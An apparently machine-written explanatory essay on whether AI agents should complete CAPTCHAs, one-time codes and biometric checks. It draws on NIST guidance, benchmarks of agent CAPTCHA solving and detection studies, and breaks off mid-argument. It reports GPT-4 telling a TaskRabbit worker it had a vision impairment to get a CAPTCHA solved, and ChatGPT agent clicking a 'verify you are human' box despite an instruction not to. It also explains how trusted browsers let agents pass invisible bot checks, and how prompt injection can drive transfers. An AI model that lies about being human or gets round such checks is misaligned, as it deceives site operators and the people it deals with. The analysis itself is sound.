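# Should AI agents ever complete two-factor, biometric or CAPTCHA checks themselves?

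## What each kind of check is meant to establish

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, typing or calling an online service, to finish a task for a user. Suppose a user asks one to reorder printer ink. The agent finds the right cartridge and opens the shop's login page, which shows a grid of photographs and tells the visitor to click every traffic light. The shop then emails the user a six-digit code and waits for someone to enter it. At the checkout, the user's phone asks for a fingerprint.

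The agent may well be able to pick out the traffic lights in a CAPTCHA. If the user has given it access to their email, it can also fetch a two-factor code sent there. It can't provide a fingerprint, but many phones accept a PIN instead, and a user can tell an agent a PIN. Whether the agent should complete these checks depends on what the shop wanted to find out from each one, which differs from check to check.

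A CAPTCHA, such as a request to pick out pictures of traffic lights, is an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard or expensive to pass with software. Some CAPTCHAs show no puzzle and instead score the visitor's behaviour, such as how the mouse moves. A one-time code, such as a number sent by email, works once or for a few minutes. A biometric check, such as a fingerprint scan, compares a bodily trait with a stored record of it.

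Codes and fingerprints are evidence of identity. Security engineers sort such evidence into three kinds, called authentication factors: something the person knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). Two-factor authentication is a login or approval that needs two different kinds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the login rules that federal agencies follow and many private firms borrow. Its *Digital Identity Model* counts a PIN plus a password as one factor, because the person knows both.

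People other than the user can steer an agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as if the user had written it.

### Five purposes

A check may be meant to establish that a human is present, that the visitor is the account holder, that they control a particular device, or that they intend this particular action. It may instead be meant only to make each attempt take some effort or money, so that a million attempts would be difficult or expensive.

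A check that establishes one fact about a user may leave others unproven. A thief who types in a stolen password is human but isn't the account holder. A teenager who knows her father's PIN can control his phone, though she isn't its owner. A man with malware on his laptop can be present and be who he says he is, but not know that a transfer is leaving his account.

The CAPTCHA has had two of these jobs for most of its history. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined it as an automated test that humans can pass and current computer programs can't, so whether a test qualifies depends on what programs can do at the time. They argued that any program with a high success rate could be used to solve an unsolved problem in AI, so either the test held or AI research gained something. That gain is less useful to a shop in 2026, when agents pass some of these tests and the shop still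 needs to tell its visitors apart. Sajka, White and Cooper (2021), in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, a draft note for the web standards body W3C, likewise treat the CAPTCHA as a way to distinguish human users from robots.

A CAPTCHA is also meant to make abuse more expensive. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes the test as a defence of open web resources against exploitation at scale. It found firms reselling both automated solving and the labour of people who solved puzzles in real time. The Scholarly Kitchen's *CAPTCHA* (2010), a blog post about the study, describes one service that had appreciable accuracy in Dutch, Korean, Vietnamese, Greek and Arabic, and got two answers right in Klingon. When a person solves a CAPTCHA for a spammer, the test is still right that a human is present, but all the site has done is make the spammer pay a small amount. *Re: CAPTCHAs*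 concludes that the test is better regarded as an economic obstacle than a technological one.

Sites still use CAPTCHAs for both purposes. The comment form under a NIST blog post on AI agents has a CAPTCHA labelled as both a test of whether the visitor is human and a way to prevent automated spam. If a user dictates a thoughtful comment and has an agent post it, the visitor is not human, but the comment is not spam. The label doesn't specify which purpose should take priority in that case.

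The current edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) lists a bot challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, among the ways to stop an attacker from locking a customer out by using up the permitted number of wrong guesses. The challenge protects the login but isn't an authentication factor, because it doesn't establish whose account it is.

A one-time code is meant to show possession. NIST's guidelines class a code that arrives by text message or comes from an app as something you have, because whoever types it in has shown control of the phone. NIST bars emailed codes for this purpose because a mailbox may open with only a password, and messages can be intercepted or rerouted on the way. The ban doesn't cover codes that only confirm an email address, because NIST does not count those as authentication. The ink shop's emailed code therefore shows that somebody can read a certain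 mailbox, from any device anywhere, which is useful evidence for a shop selling ink but would be weak evidence for a bank.

NIST allows biometric checks only together with a physical device, for two reasons. Fingerprints and faces are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face and people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch. A biometric comparison also yields only a probability of a match, whereas a password is either right or wrong. NIST requires that a system wrongly accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, and that figure assumes an impostor who makes no effort to imitate anyone. NIST also prefers that the comparison happen on the device. A shop then receives only a message from a phone it already associates with the account, and relies on the phone to have checked the fingerprint or face.

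The table sets common checks against the five purposes. The grades are inferences from the rules and studies above, not NIST's own.

| Check | A human is present | This is the account holder | The person controls a given device | The person intends this action | Abuse at scale costs something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Weakly | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Well, while solving stays expensive |
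| Password | Not at all | Weakly | Not at all | Weakly | Weakly |
| Emailed code | Weakly | Weakly | Not at all | Weakly | Weakly |
| Texted or app-generated code | Weakly | Weakly alone, well with a password | Well, unless someone relays the code | Weakly | Weakly |
| Fingerprint prompt on the user's phone | Well, less so if a PIN will do | Well | Well | Weakly, unless the prompt shows the action | Weakly |
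| Face capture with no button to press | Weakly | Weakly | Not at all | Not at all | Weakly |

The stronger checks rate poorly in the last column because a check such as a fingerprint prompt protects one account from outsiders. A spammer who opens a thousand accounts is the rightful holder of all of them, so he can pass every login. The fourth column matters most for agents, and no check in the table rates well there on its own.

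### Authentication intent

That column partly measures what NIST calls authentication intent, which is confirmation, through a deliberate act, that the person means to authenticate now. A login process establishes intent if it requires the person to respond explicitly every time the site asks for proof of identity, both at the first login and at any later repeat of it. The rule is meant to guard against malware, which could otherwise use a security key left plugged into a laptop to answer login requests all day without the owner noticing.

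A person can show intent by typing in a code, pressing a button on a security key, removing and reinserting the key, or re-entering the device's PIN. NIST requires the authenticator itself, meaning the key, app or device that supplies the proof, to establish intent, so by implication a tick box on the shop's own page would not be enough. A face scan alone may not be enough either, because a phone's front camera can easily capture its owner's face while the owner is reading the news. A system that relies on a face must therefore add an explicit step, such as a tap on a button.

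How much a login check must establish depends on how sure the site needs to be. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* describes three grades of login. The lowest gives basic confidence, can run on a password alone, and does not require proof of intent, meaning evidence that the person meant to log in. The middle grade requires two factors but only recommends proof of intent. The highest requires proof of intent and a cryptographic key that cannot be copied off the device. An ordinary two-factor login at a shop or an email provider resembles the middle grade, so NIST's rules would not require proof of intent for the kind of login a consumer's agent is most likely to meet.

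NIST has also changed what it counts as a deliberate act. Many services used to send a request to the user's phone, show a secret number there and on the login page, and let the user tap "approve" if the two matched. Attackers found that they could send repeated requests until the tired user approved one to make them stop. The 2025 guidelines no longer accept this method. The user must now transfer the secret number from the phone to the login page or the other way, which NIST says gives more assurance that the user is actively taking part in the session.

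That reasoning depends on the user having to read six digits and type them. An agent with access to the user's messages can do both in a second without the user noticing. The login still succeeds, but it no longer shows that the user was paying attention, and the site cannot detect this from the code.

### Logging in is not agreeing

Even when the user types the code, this shows only that they intend to log in, not that they approve of what happens in the account for the rest of the day.

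A single login can cover a long session. At the lowest of its three grades, NIST recommends that a site ask the person to authenticate again after no more than 30 days. For the middle grade, it recommends 24 hours, or one hour without activity. The highest grade has a firm limit of 12 hours. Until the person authenticates again, the site accepts every click on the strength of a login that may have happened hours or even weeks earlier.

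Security engineers have long known that a valid login doesn't prove the user intended a later request, and cross-site request forgery exploits this gap. NIST's *Glossary* illustrates the attack with a customer who has her bank open in one browser window and clicks a malicious link in an email. If the bank's site is vulnerable, the click can authorise a large transfer. The bank has correctly identified the customer, and the request comes from her own computer, but the bank has no evidence that she wanted to send the money.

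The old attack needed a flaw in the bank's website. An agent working inside the customer's logged-in session can make the transfer through the bank's ordinary forms, so an attacker who gets a prompt injection in front of it doesn't need such a flaw. Even a strong login check doesn't prevent this, because it happens before the transfer and establishes only who logged in, not whether the customer approved the transfer.

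The usual remedy is to ask again just before the action that needs approval, which is presumably why the ink shop put its fingerprint request at the checkout. How much that helps depends on what the phone displays. If the screen shows the price and the shop's name, a fingerprint is fair evidence that the user wants to pay that price to that shop. If it only asks the user to confirm their identity, the shop has only confirmed again who the user is. Payment rules in the EU and UK go further and tie the approval code to one amount and one payee.

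### A model with no agent in it

All of these rules assume a person at the keyboard. NIST defines the subject of a login as a person, and the login itself as a session between "a person and a system". An agent that types its user's password and code has no role of its own in this model, and the site treats it as the user.

Even the stronger grades of login are designed to protect against stolen credentials, not against a user who hands them over willingly. NIST says this in the introduction to its authentication volume and adds that very few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing. It makes users responsible for keeping their secrets to themselves. On a plain reading, a user who gives an agent a one-time code has gone against the guidelines, but the check will still pass.

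NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, reports that giving agents personal and work credentials has quickly become common. It calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts, mainly because nobody can tell afterwards who did what. It also concedes that consumer businesses may struggle to tell an agent from a human once the agent holds the user's credentials, and that people will keep sharing them until a secure method is just as easy.

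NIST has not settled what an agent should present in place of its user's secrets. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pose as an open question what would count as strong authentication for an agent. Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, says in GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats* that multi-factor authentication is a vastly different idea for a machine than for a person. A person's password is in her head, her phone is in her pocket and her fingerprint is on her hand, so a thief has to steal each in a different way. When an agent holds a password and can open a mailbox, whoever hijacks that one program gets access to both.

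### Three positions

People who set rules for agents tend to take one of three positions. The strictest is that agents should never complete these checks, because a site can no longer learn anything about a person from a check that software can pass for them. The most permissive is that an agent may complete any check its user has authorised it to complete, since the account, phone and money belong to the user. The third is that it depends on the check's purpose, so the same agent might be allowed to solve a CAPTCHA but have to leave a fingerprint scan to its user.

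## How often AI agents pass CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA puzzle, such as a grid of traffic lights, separates people from software only if software usually fails it, and in 2026 the best AI models often pass. How often they pass depends on the puzzle and on whether the site also examines the clicks and drags used to answer it. Many sites now show a puzzle only if something looks wrong, so an agent's success there depends on whether a background check detects it.

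### Ten kinds of puzzle

The most detailed recent figures come from *HLL* (Humanity's Last Line of Verification), a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that Song, Su and colleagues released in June 2026. *HLL* tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser. Each model viewed the page, clicked, typed or dragged, then viewed the page again, repeating this until it submitted an answer or hit a limit. The models had to copy distorted letters, drag a slider or a jigsaw piece into place, click icons or objects in a photograph in a given order, and pick every picture in a category. They also had to find the patch missing from an image, swap misplaced tiles, solve a small logic or arithmetic problem, and rearrange a board to get five in a row.

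In the basic setting, the puzzle appeared on a clean page and only the final answer counted. A second setting surrounded it with irrelevant or deceptive web content. Song and colleagues also made harder versions of five of the ten kinds of puzzle, for example by narrowing the slider's target. For eight kinds, they also checked the process and counted a right answer only if the recorded clicks and drags supported it. For example, the agent had to drag the slider across the screen and restore the picture using legal swaps.

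| Model | Clean page, ten kinds | Cluttered page, ten kinds | Five kinds, normal → harder | Eight kinds, answer only → process checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 97.8% → 62.0% | 88.0% → 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 73.7% → 24.0% | 71.3% → 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 79.2% → 37.0% | 65.8% → 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 47.0% → 9.0% | 51.0% → 11.3% |
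| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 32.6% → 6.0% | 29.6% → 5.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 15.8% → 10.0% | 11.9% → 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 15.6% → 4.0% | 10.3% → 1.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 1.2% → 0.0% | 0.7% → 2.5% |

(The normal-difficulty figures in the fourth column are averages of the published scores for those five kinds, so that each model's two numbers cover the same puzzles.)

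Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% of the clean puzzles, well ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its lowest score on any of the ten kinds of puzzle was 55.5%, for clicking icons in order, so none of them would reliably have kept it out. Distorted letters stopped almost none of the eight models, and four copied them correctly every time. Qwen-Max, the lowest scorer, solved fewer than one in ten clean puzzles, so how often AI agents get past a site's CAPTCHAs depends a good deal on which models they use.

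Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by about 11 percentage points with clutter, 36 with harder puzzles and 64 with the process check. The process check lowered its score from 88.0% to 23.8% on the same eight kinds of puzzle, and from 96.5% to zero on the tile puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest under the process check, at 45.0%, although it trailed Claude by a wide margin when only the answer counted. Working out where a slider should end up and dragging it there believably seem to be different skills, and the models were much better at the first.

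Claude Opus 4.6's 23.8% pass rate was measured under process rules that Song and colleagues wrote themselves. They did not try to reproduce a working site's full bot detection, so the figure is not the rate at which the model gets past a commercial CAPTCHA. They also report no human score, so HLL doesn't show how many people would fail the same check. This matters because a rule that stops three-quarters of agents is of little use to a shop if it also stops a third of the customers.

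Some of the variation in the table is noise. GPT-5.4 did better at restoring tiles with the process check (50.25%) than without it (36.5%), though a stricter rule can't make a puzzle easier. Its score on sliders also rose from 68.5% to 100% when the page became more cluttered. Song and colleagues ran the settings in separate batches, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference, but noise on that scale doesn't explain a fall of 64 points. HLL also allowed up to 20 minutes per puzzle, and real ones can expire sooner. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) relays a case in which a powerful Claude model deliberated over an image test until the test timed out.

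### Old puzzles, new puzzles

Unlike HLL, some other benchmarks allow a comparison with people. Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark that originally had 225 puzzles of 20 kinds, did not stay difficult for long. In February 2026, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved Open CaptchaWorld's animal-picking puzzles every time. On its "Bingo" puzzles, where the visitor swaps two cells to complete a line, the models succeeded 80 to 90% of the time.

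For *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 4,000 new puzzles of the same 20 kinds and tested newer models on them in September. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 69.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 (an older model, from 2025) 55.6%, and GPT-5.4 49.4%. Two people using the same interface solved 94.1%.

People's advantage over the models varied widely by puzzle. On grids of nine pictures, the format closest to the ink shop's traffic lights, people scored only 65.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 64.0%. On another grid puzzle, where the visitor selects the correct patches, people scored 73.5% and no model scored above 12.5%. On counting dice, people scored 83.0% and the best model 22.5%. A pass on the dice puzzle is therefore much stronger evidence that a visitor is human than a pass on the nine-picture grid, which is almost no evidence at all.

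Scores vary between benchmarks, even for the same model. GPT-5.4 solved 70.0% of HLL's clean puzzles but 49.4% of these, and only 20.0% on Bingo, which its predecessor had apparently mastered. This may be partly because the software around the model gives it different information in different tests. Zhang and colleagues supplied only screenshots, while the software in Liu and colleagues' tests also gave the model a list of the page's clickable elements.

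Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, with 9 billion parameters, on CAPTCHAs of these 20 kinds. The share it solved rose from 11.4% to 70.5%, and then to 71.7% after a further round of training, slightly above the best commercial model in the study. This result matters more to site operators than the ranking of the large models, because a company can train its flagship model to refuse CAPTCHAs, but someone who wants to flood a site with fake accounts can use a small specialised model that hasn't been trained to refuse them.

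In Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, Liu and colleagues try to make CAPTCHAs hard for agents again. Their 27 new kinds of puzzle depend on things people do without much thought, such as following motion, judging shadows or keeping track of an object that disappears behind another. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average. The best agent, running GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%. Raising the reasoning setting barely helped, with Gemini 3 Flash going from 0.6% at its lowest setting to 3.2% at its highest.

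Liu and colleagues kept a type of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of a pilot batch and people passed more than 90%, so a gap between that model and people was almost guaranteed. Five other models did about as badly, which is stronger evidence because the puzzles weren't selected against them directly. But models nearly solved Open CaptchaWorld's logic puzzles within about a year, and there is no obvious reason why Liu and colleagues' puzzles should last much longer. None of these benchmarks includes a GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model, so their scores probably understate what the newest agents can do.

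### What an attempt costs

Liu and colleagues argue that attacking their puzzles would be financially ruinous. Running GPT-5.2 on them cost $3,122. The model probably attempted the smaller test set of 135 puzzles, because its scores on individual kinds of puzzle are all multiples of 20%, as they would be with five puzzles of each kind. If so, each attempt cost about $23, and its 5.9% success rate corresponds to eight solved puzzles, at roughly $390 each.

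Nobody creating spam accounts would pay that much. Gemini 3 Flash cost far less, with a total bill of $6.50. Its scores are consistent with it having tried all 519 puzzles, which works out to a little over one cent per attempt. At a success rate of 3.2%, each solved puzzle cost around 40 cents. That price would still deter most spammers, but it is a thousandth of the GPT-5.2 figure, even though the puzzles had been selected to defeat Gemini 3 Flash.

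Ordinary CAPTCHAs cost far less to solve. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial services that solve CAPTCHAs using human workers, software or both, and that charged between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand. All seven succeeded in all 100 trials on each version of reCAPTCHA v2, Google's tick-box and picture-grid test. Only two handled hCaptcha, a rival test. On its harder puzzles, one succeeded every time and the other 58% of the time.

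These services also limit how much protection a puzzle that is hard for AI can provide. Attackers can pay people to solve the Next-Gen puzzles, which are easy for humans. Motoyama and colleagues found a market for this labour in 2010, and solving times of 40 to 90 seconds at several of the services in *Broken Gates* are consistent with humans still doing some of the work.

General AI agents are slower than people at unfamiliar CAPTCHAs. The strongest reasoning models needed between 16 and 77 minutes for a single Next-Gen puzzle. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining CAPTCHA* that software now passes the tests faster than people do. That may be true of the quickest solving services, which returned reCAPTCHA v2 answers in under 11 seconds.

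### Second and third tries

Single-try scores understate how often an agent can get into a site that allows retries. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under HLL's process check, so with three independent tries it would fail every time with probability 0.55³, or about 17%, and get through about 83% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 23.8%, would get through about 56% of the time.

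Real tries aren't independent, however, because an agent that fails one kind of puzzle tends to fail it again. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.25% of HLL's process-checked board puzzles but 12.5% of its jigsaws. If a site keeps offering jigsaws, Gemini has a 33% chance of passing at least one in three tries. Repeating that calculation for each of the eight kinds of puzzle and averaging the results gives 76% for Gemini rather than 83%, and 49% for Claude rather than 56%.

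Zhang and colleagues measured the effect directly by running their trained model on every puzzle five times. It solved 70.5% on a single try and 86.0% within five. If each try had an independent 70.5% chance of success, it would have solved 99.8% within five. Most of the shortfall comes from the kinds of puzzle the model can't solve. On slider puzzles it improved from 42.2% to 91.0%, close to what independent tries would give. On puzzles that require selecting patches, it rose only from 9.6% to 27.5%, because it failed most of them on every attempt.

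An agent's chance of passing on a retry also depends on how the site responds to failure. If the site serves a different kind of puzzle after each miss, the agent may get one it is better at, and the simple formula becomes more accurate. If the site limits attempts or treats a failure as suspicious, the second try is harder than the first. HLL's rules set a maximum number of attempts per puzzle, so some of the successes behind the 45% and 23.8% may already include a retry.

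### Whether sites notice

Ousat and colleagues checked the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites and found one of four major CAPTCHA services on 35,786 of them. The true number of sites is higher, because CAPTCHAs often sit on inner pages such as sign-up forms. Two-thirds of the 35,786 sites used reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle, so an agent's skill at solving puzzles doesn't help it pass. reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score from 0 to 1 based on the browser and the visitor's behaviour, and the site decides what to do about a low score.

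Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five systems that work mostly in the background, including the company's own product, Proof of Human. Roundtable ran 150 automated sessions against each system, a third by AI agents and the rest by simple scripts and browser automation tools. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Proof of Human had the highest rate, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, and FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare's Turnstile had the lowest. Roundtable says the top three did better because they examine how a visitor behaves as well as the device, while the bottom two rely mainly on the device and the network. The rates combine all three kinds of bot, so they don't show how often each system caught an AI agent.

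Roundtable was testing a product it sells, so its results deserve some suspicion. It counted hCaptcha as having caught the bot whenever a puzzle appeared and the agent didn't solve it. Many agents refuse to attempt CAPTCHAs, so some of hCaptcha's "detections" were agents declining to continue. Roundtable says most agents that did try solved the puzzle easily, and it calls the hCaptcha result an upper bound.

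The test also left out false positives, people the detector mistakes for bots. A detection rate is not very informative without that number, because a detector that flags every visitor catches every agent. Roundtable's *Invisible, continuous verification*, a product page, reports that its detector caught 98.8% of agents and wrongly flagged 0.2% of legitimate users on the company's own benchmark. If 100 of a shop's 10,000 visits were by agents, a detector with those rates would flag about 99 agents and 20 people, so about one in six flagged visitors would be a customer. That would be tolerable if the shop only asked flagged visitors an extra question, but bad if it cancelled their orders.

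Another seller, Resemble AI, also reports that its own detector outperformed rival products. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, describes a test in which Resemble's detector caught at least 98.8% of the agents and six existing tools each caught no more than 14.8%. Resemble gave neither a sample size nor an error rate for humans. Both companies report that rival products miss many automated visitors, but neither result helps much in choosing a replacement.

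*Broken Gates* is the better guide, because its academic team wasn't selling a detector and checked each result against live services. It partly supports Roundtable's ranking. Ousat and colleagues found that reCAPTCHA v3 was the strictest of the four defences against agents in their default state, and even paid solving services got past it only 23% of the time on average. Turnstile let several agents through but consistently refused one, so how strict it looks depends on which agents a tester picks.

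The same detector can look strict in one test and useless in another because its score depends on the browser the agent uses. Ousat and colleagues showed this by keeping the agent fixed and changing only the browser. In an unfamiliar browser, reCAPTCHA v3 gave the agent 0.1, far below the usual pass mark of 0.5. In a browser with an established, signed-in Google account, successful runs scored between 0.7 and 1.0. Changing the AI model made no difference to the verdict. Across four models and two agent programs, every login the agent completed also passed the check.

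reCAPTCHA v3 was mostly recognising a familiar browser. An agent that runs on a company's servers will often look unfamiliar, while one that works inside its user's everyday browser can look like the user. The agent in the user's browser also has the user's accounts open.

Some agents stopped voluntarily. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, declined every login in the study, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Another agent, Manus, tried to get past every defence and failed. Both cases might look much the same in a site's logs, which would make it hard for the operator to know whether its CAPTCHA is working or agents are choosing not to proceed.

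Site operators also can't easily count the agents that get through. Bot-detection systems measure only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature (Fortune, 2026). An agent that gets through in an ordinary browser is counted as a person unless it signs its requests to identify itself as an agent.

### What a pass is worth

In *CaptchaArena*, people passed 94.1% of the time and agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 69.2% of the time. If half of a site's visitors were people and half were these agents, and both did as well as in the benchmark, about 58% of the visitors who passed would be people. By this rough estimate, solving the puzzle raises the probability that a visitor is a person only slightly, from 50% to 58%.

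A failure is more informative than a pass. If equal numbers of people and agents take the test, about 84% of those who fail are agents, because 5.9% of people fail compared with 30.8% of agents. When the agents use GPT-5.2 on the Next-Gen puzzles, a pass is also useful because 94% of those who pass are people, at least until an attacker starts paying people to solve the puzzles. When agents use a solving service that always succeeds on reCAPTCHA v2, a pass is no evidence that the user is a person.

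These calculations assume one model and an even split of visitors, which no real site has. They still support Ousat and colleagues' advice to treat a completed challenge as weak evidence. A shop can reasonably count a solved CAPTCHA towards accepting a comment or showing a search page, but it shouldn't treat one as proof that a person is there.

The case for CAPTCHAs is stronger when it rests on the cost they add to attacks. hCaptcha (2026) argues that they reduce the total volume of attacks by making them slower and more expensive. The company has an obvious interest in that argument, but it is plausible because much abuse is barely profitable. At the solving services' prices, a million solved puzzles cost between $100 and $5,000. That is enough to discourage someone who earns a tenth of a cent from each spam comment. It won't stop a thief who expects to take $50 from one account in every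 thousand, because a thousand solved puzzles cost at most $5.

The invisible checks may lose some of this advantage. An attacker bears the cost of a puzzle again on every attempt. In *Broken Gates*, once an agent was working in a browser that reCAPTCHA v3 trusted, the check added no measurable cost to later attempts, and the same browser profile kept working across different agents and test sites. The attacker's main expense was acquiring the account, and they could spread that expense over all the visits they made while the account lasted.

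## Whether an agent should solve a CAPTCHA for its user

An agent that reaches a CAPTCHA can try to solve it, pause while the user solves it, stop and tell the user what blocked it, or look for a route that the site offers to agents.

Suppose a user wants a table for four on Friday, and the restaurant's booking page shows a picture-grid CAPTCHA. If the agent solves it, she gets her table without knowing there was a check. If the agent hands it to her while she is at her phone, solving it takes her perhaps half a minute. If she is asleep, the agent has to stop, and she may lose the table. If the restaurant has a separate route for agents, using that would suit everyone. The restaurant might accept bookings through an app that connects to the agent, or let in agents that identify themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how a site can let in OpenAI's browser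 agent by recognising the signature it attaches to its requests.

An agent can choose whether to solve a CAPTCHA only when the test is visible, such as a tick box, grid or slider. It passes or fails a background check such as reCAPTCHA v3 just by browsing, so there is no task to hand over to the user.

### The case for solving

One argument for allowing it is that the agent is the user's tool, like a browser. Browsers already fill in addresses and remember passwords, and few people think a shop is entitled to make customers type their own postcodes. On this view, if the user may solve a CAPTCHA herself, her software may solve it for her. Google's help page for its browser agent, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, fits this view because it makes users responsible for whatever the agent does during a task, including its mistakes.

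An agent can fill in a postcode just as a browser does, because a postcode is the same whoever types it. The comparison is weaker for CAPTCHAs, which are meant to require a person's effort, or at least evidence of it. Software that solves one gives the site evidence of effort that the person didn't make.

A second argument is that the user is real and present, so the site gets a true answer even if software did the clicking. But a user who is present can usually solve the puzzle herself. People averaged 31 seconds even on the puzzles that Liu and colleagues designed to defeat AI. And often the user isn't present. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the agent can keep working after users close their computers, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes browser tasks scheduled to run daily or weekly. The argument therefore works best for a user who is present but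 can't solve the puzzle.

Many users have trouble solving CAPTCHAs themselves. The W3C note by Sajka, White and Cooper points out that distorted letters require people who are blind, have low vision or are dyslexic to do what they are least able to do. Audio versions present the same problem for people who are deaf or hard of hearing, and someone who is both deaf and blind may be unable to use either. Logic puzzles can exclude people with cognitive disabilities, and tests built on English words can exclude people who don't read English.

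Handing a CAPTCHA back to the user doesn't help people who can't solve it. If an agent pauses and asks a blind woman to pick out the traffic lights, she faces the same test that already blocked her. The site's owner has no good reason to turn her away, because she is a real person who is present and wants to book the table.

An agent can reasonably solve a visible CAPTCHA puzzle for a user who says a disability prevents her from doing it, as long as it tells her that it has. The exception shouldn't cover people who merely find CAPTCHAs tedious, because nearly everyone does. An agent can't check whether its user is blind, and a spammer can claim to be, but spammers can already buy solved puzzles for half a cent each or less, so taking users at their word helps spammers very little. Sites should offer alternatives, as the W3C note asks, but a user who needs to book a table for this Friday can't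 wait for them.

An AI model has falsely claimed a disability to get a CAPTCHA solved. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center tested what the model could do with access to money and other people's labour. According to OpenAI's safety report, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model, which the testers had told to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

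The excuse was believable because it is true of many people. Each false use gives workers and sites another reason to doubt the next person who offers it.

### The case against

To pass some CAPTCHAs, an agent must falsely state that it is human. In July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent encountered a "verify you are human" tick box from the web security company Cloudflare. Tyson, a news editor at Tom's Hardware, reports that the agent announced it would click the box to complete the verification. Dexerto's *ChatGPT has officially passed the ‘I Am Not a Robot’ captcha test* adds that the agent got past such boxes despite an instruction not to complete CAPTCHAs. OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental body's monitor of AI incidents, classes the episode as a hazard because press coverage reported no actual harm.

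A defender of the agent could say that the words beside the box hardly matter, because the software examines the browser and the visitor's behaviour and would admit a person who thought the box meant "next". They could add that the user is human and the agent is clicking for her. This is a fair point about the wording, but the site's operator will still treat the visitor as a person because of that click, and the agent's developer could have prevented the mistake. The objection about false statements also applies only to tests that come with a statement. Dragging a jigsaw piece into place asserts nothing, so someone who objected only to lying would have to let the agent do it.

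A broader objection is that the site never agreed to admit the agent. A user can let an agent use her account, phone and money, but she can't waive the site's rules about automated visitors. OpenAI accepts this and tells users that each website ultimately decides whether to allow its agent's traffic. The company also has reasons to sympathise with site operators, since it uses CAPTCHAs itself to reduce bots and spam, as its *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT* explains.

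In reply, a CAPTCHA is poor evidence of what a site's owner wants today. A restaurant that installed one in 2019 to stop fake bookings was probably not thinking about AI agents, and might be delighted to have a real customer's agent book a table. That is a good reason for agents' developers to ask sites what they want. When an agent solves the puzzle without asking, its developer has guessed the owner's wishes, and has guessed in its own customer's favour. (Whether the site's rules bind the user in law is a separate question.)

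Scale also matters. Suppose 3,000 people each ask an agent to check a popular restaurant for cancellations once a minute. Each person wants one table, and none is a spammer, but the restaurant's website receives more than four million extra visits a day. People checking by hand would get bored. They would also get bored if the agent had to hand them a CAPTCHA on every visit, because a thousand puzzles at 31 seconds each take more than eight hours.

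This argument is weaker when applied to deliberate abuse. Serious spammers don't need a consumer agent because CAPTCHA-solving services are so cheap, so a refusal by ChatGPT or Claude adds almost nothing to their costs. Refusing does more to restrain large numbers of well-meaning users, but a site could also do that by limiting how often each account can make requests.

Handing the CAPTCHA to the user doesn't give the site's operator everything they might want either, because the agent carries on once the user has solved it, perhaps for another twenty minutes. An operator who wants no automation at all has gained very little. But every pass still takes some of a person's time, and a user who is looking at the page may notice that the agent is about to book the wrong date.

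### Whether the habit spreads

The remaining objection is that solving CAPTCHAs might teach an agent to treat checks as obstacles, and it may then treat more important checks the same way. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and some of those tasks may require getting past a CAPTCHA.

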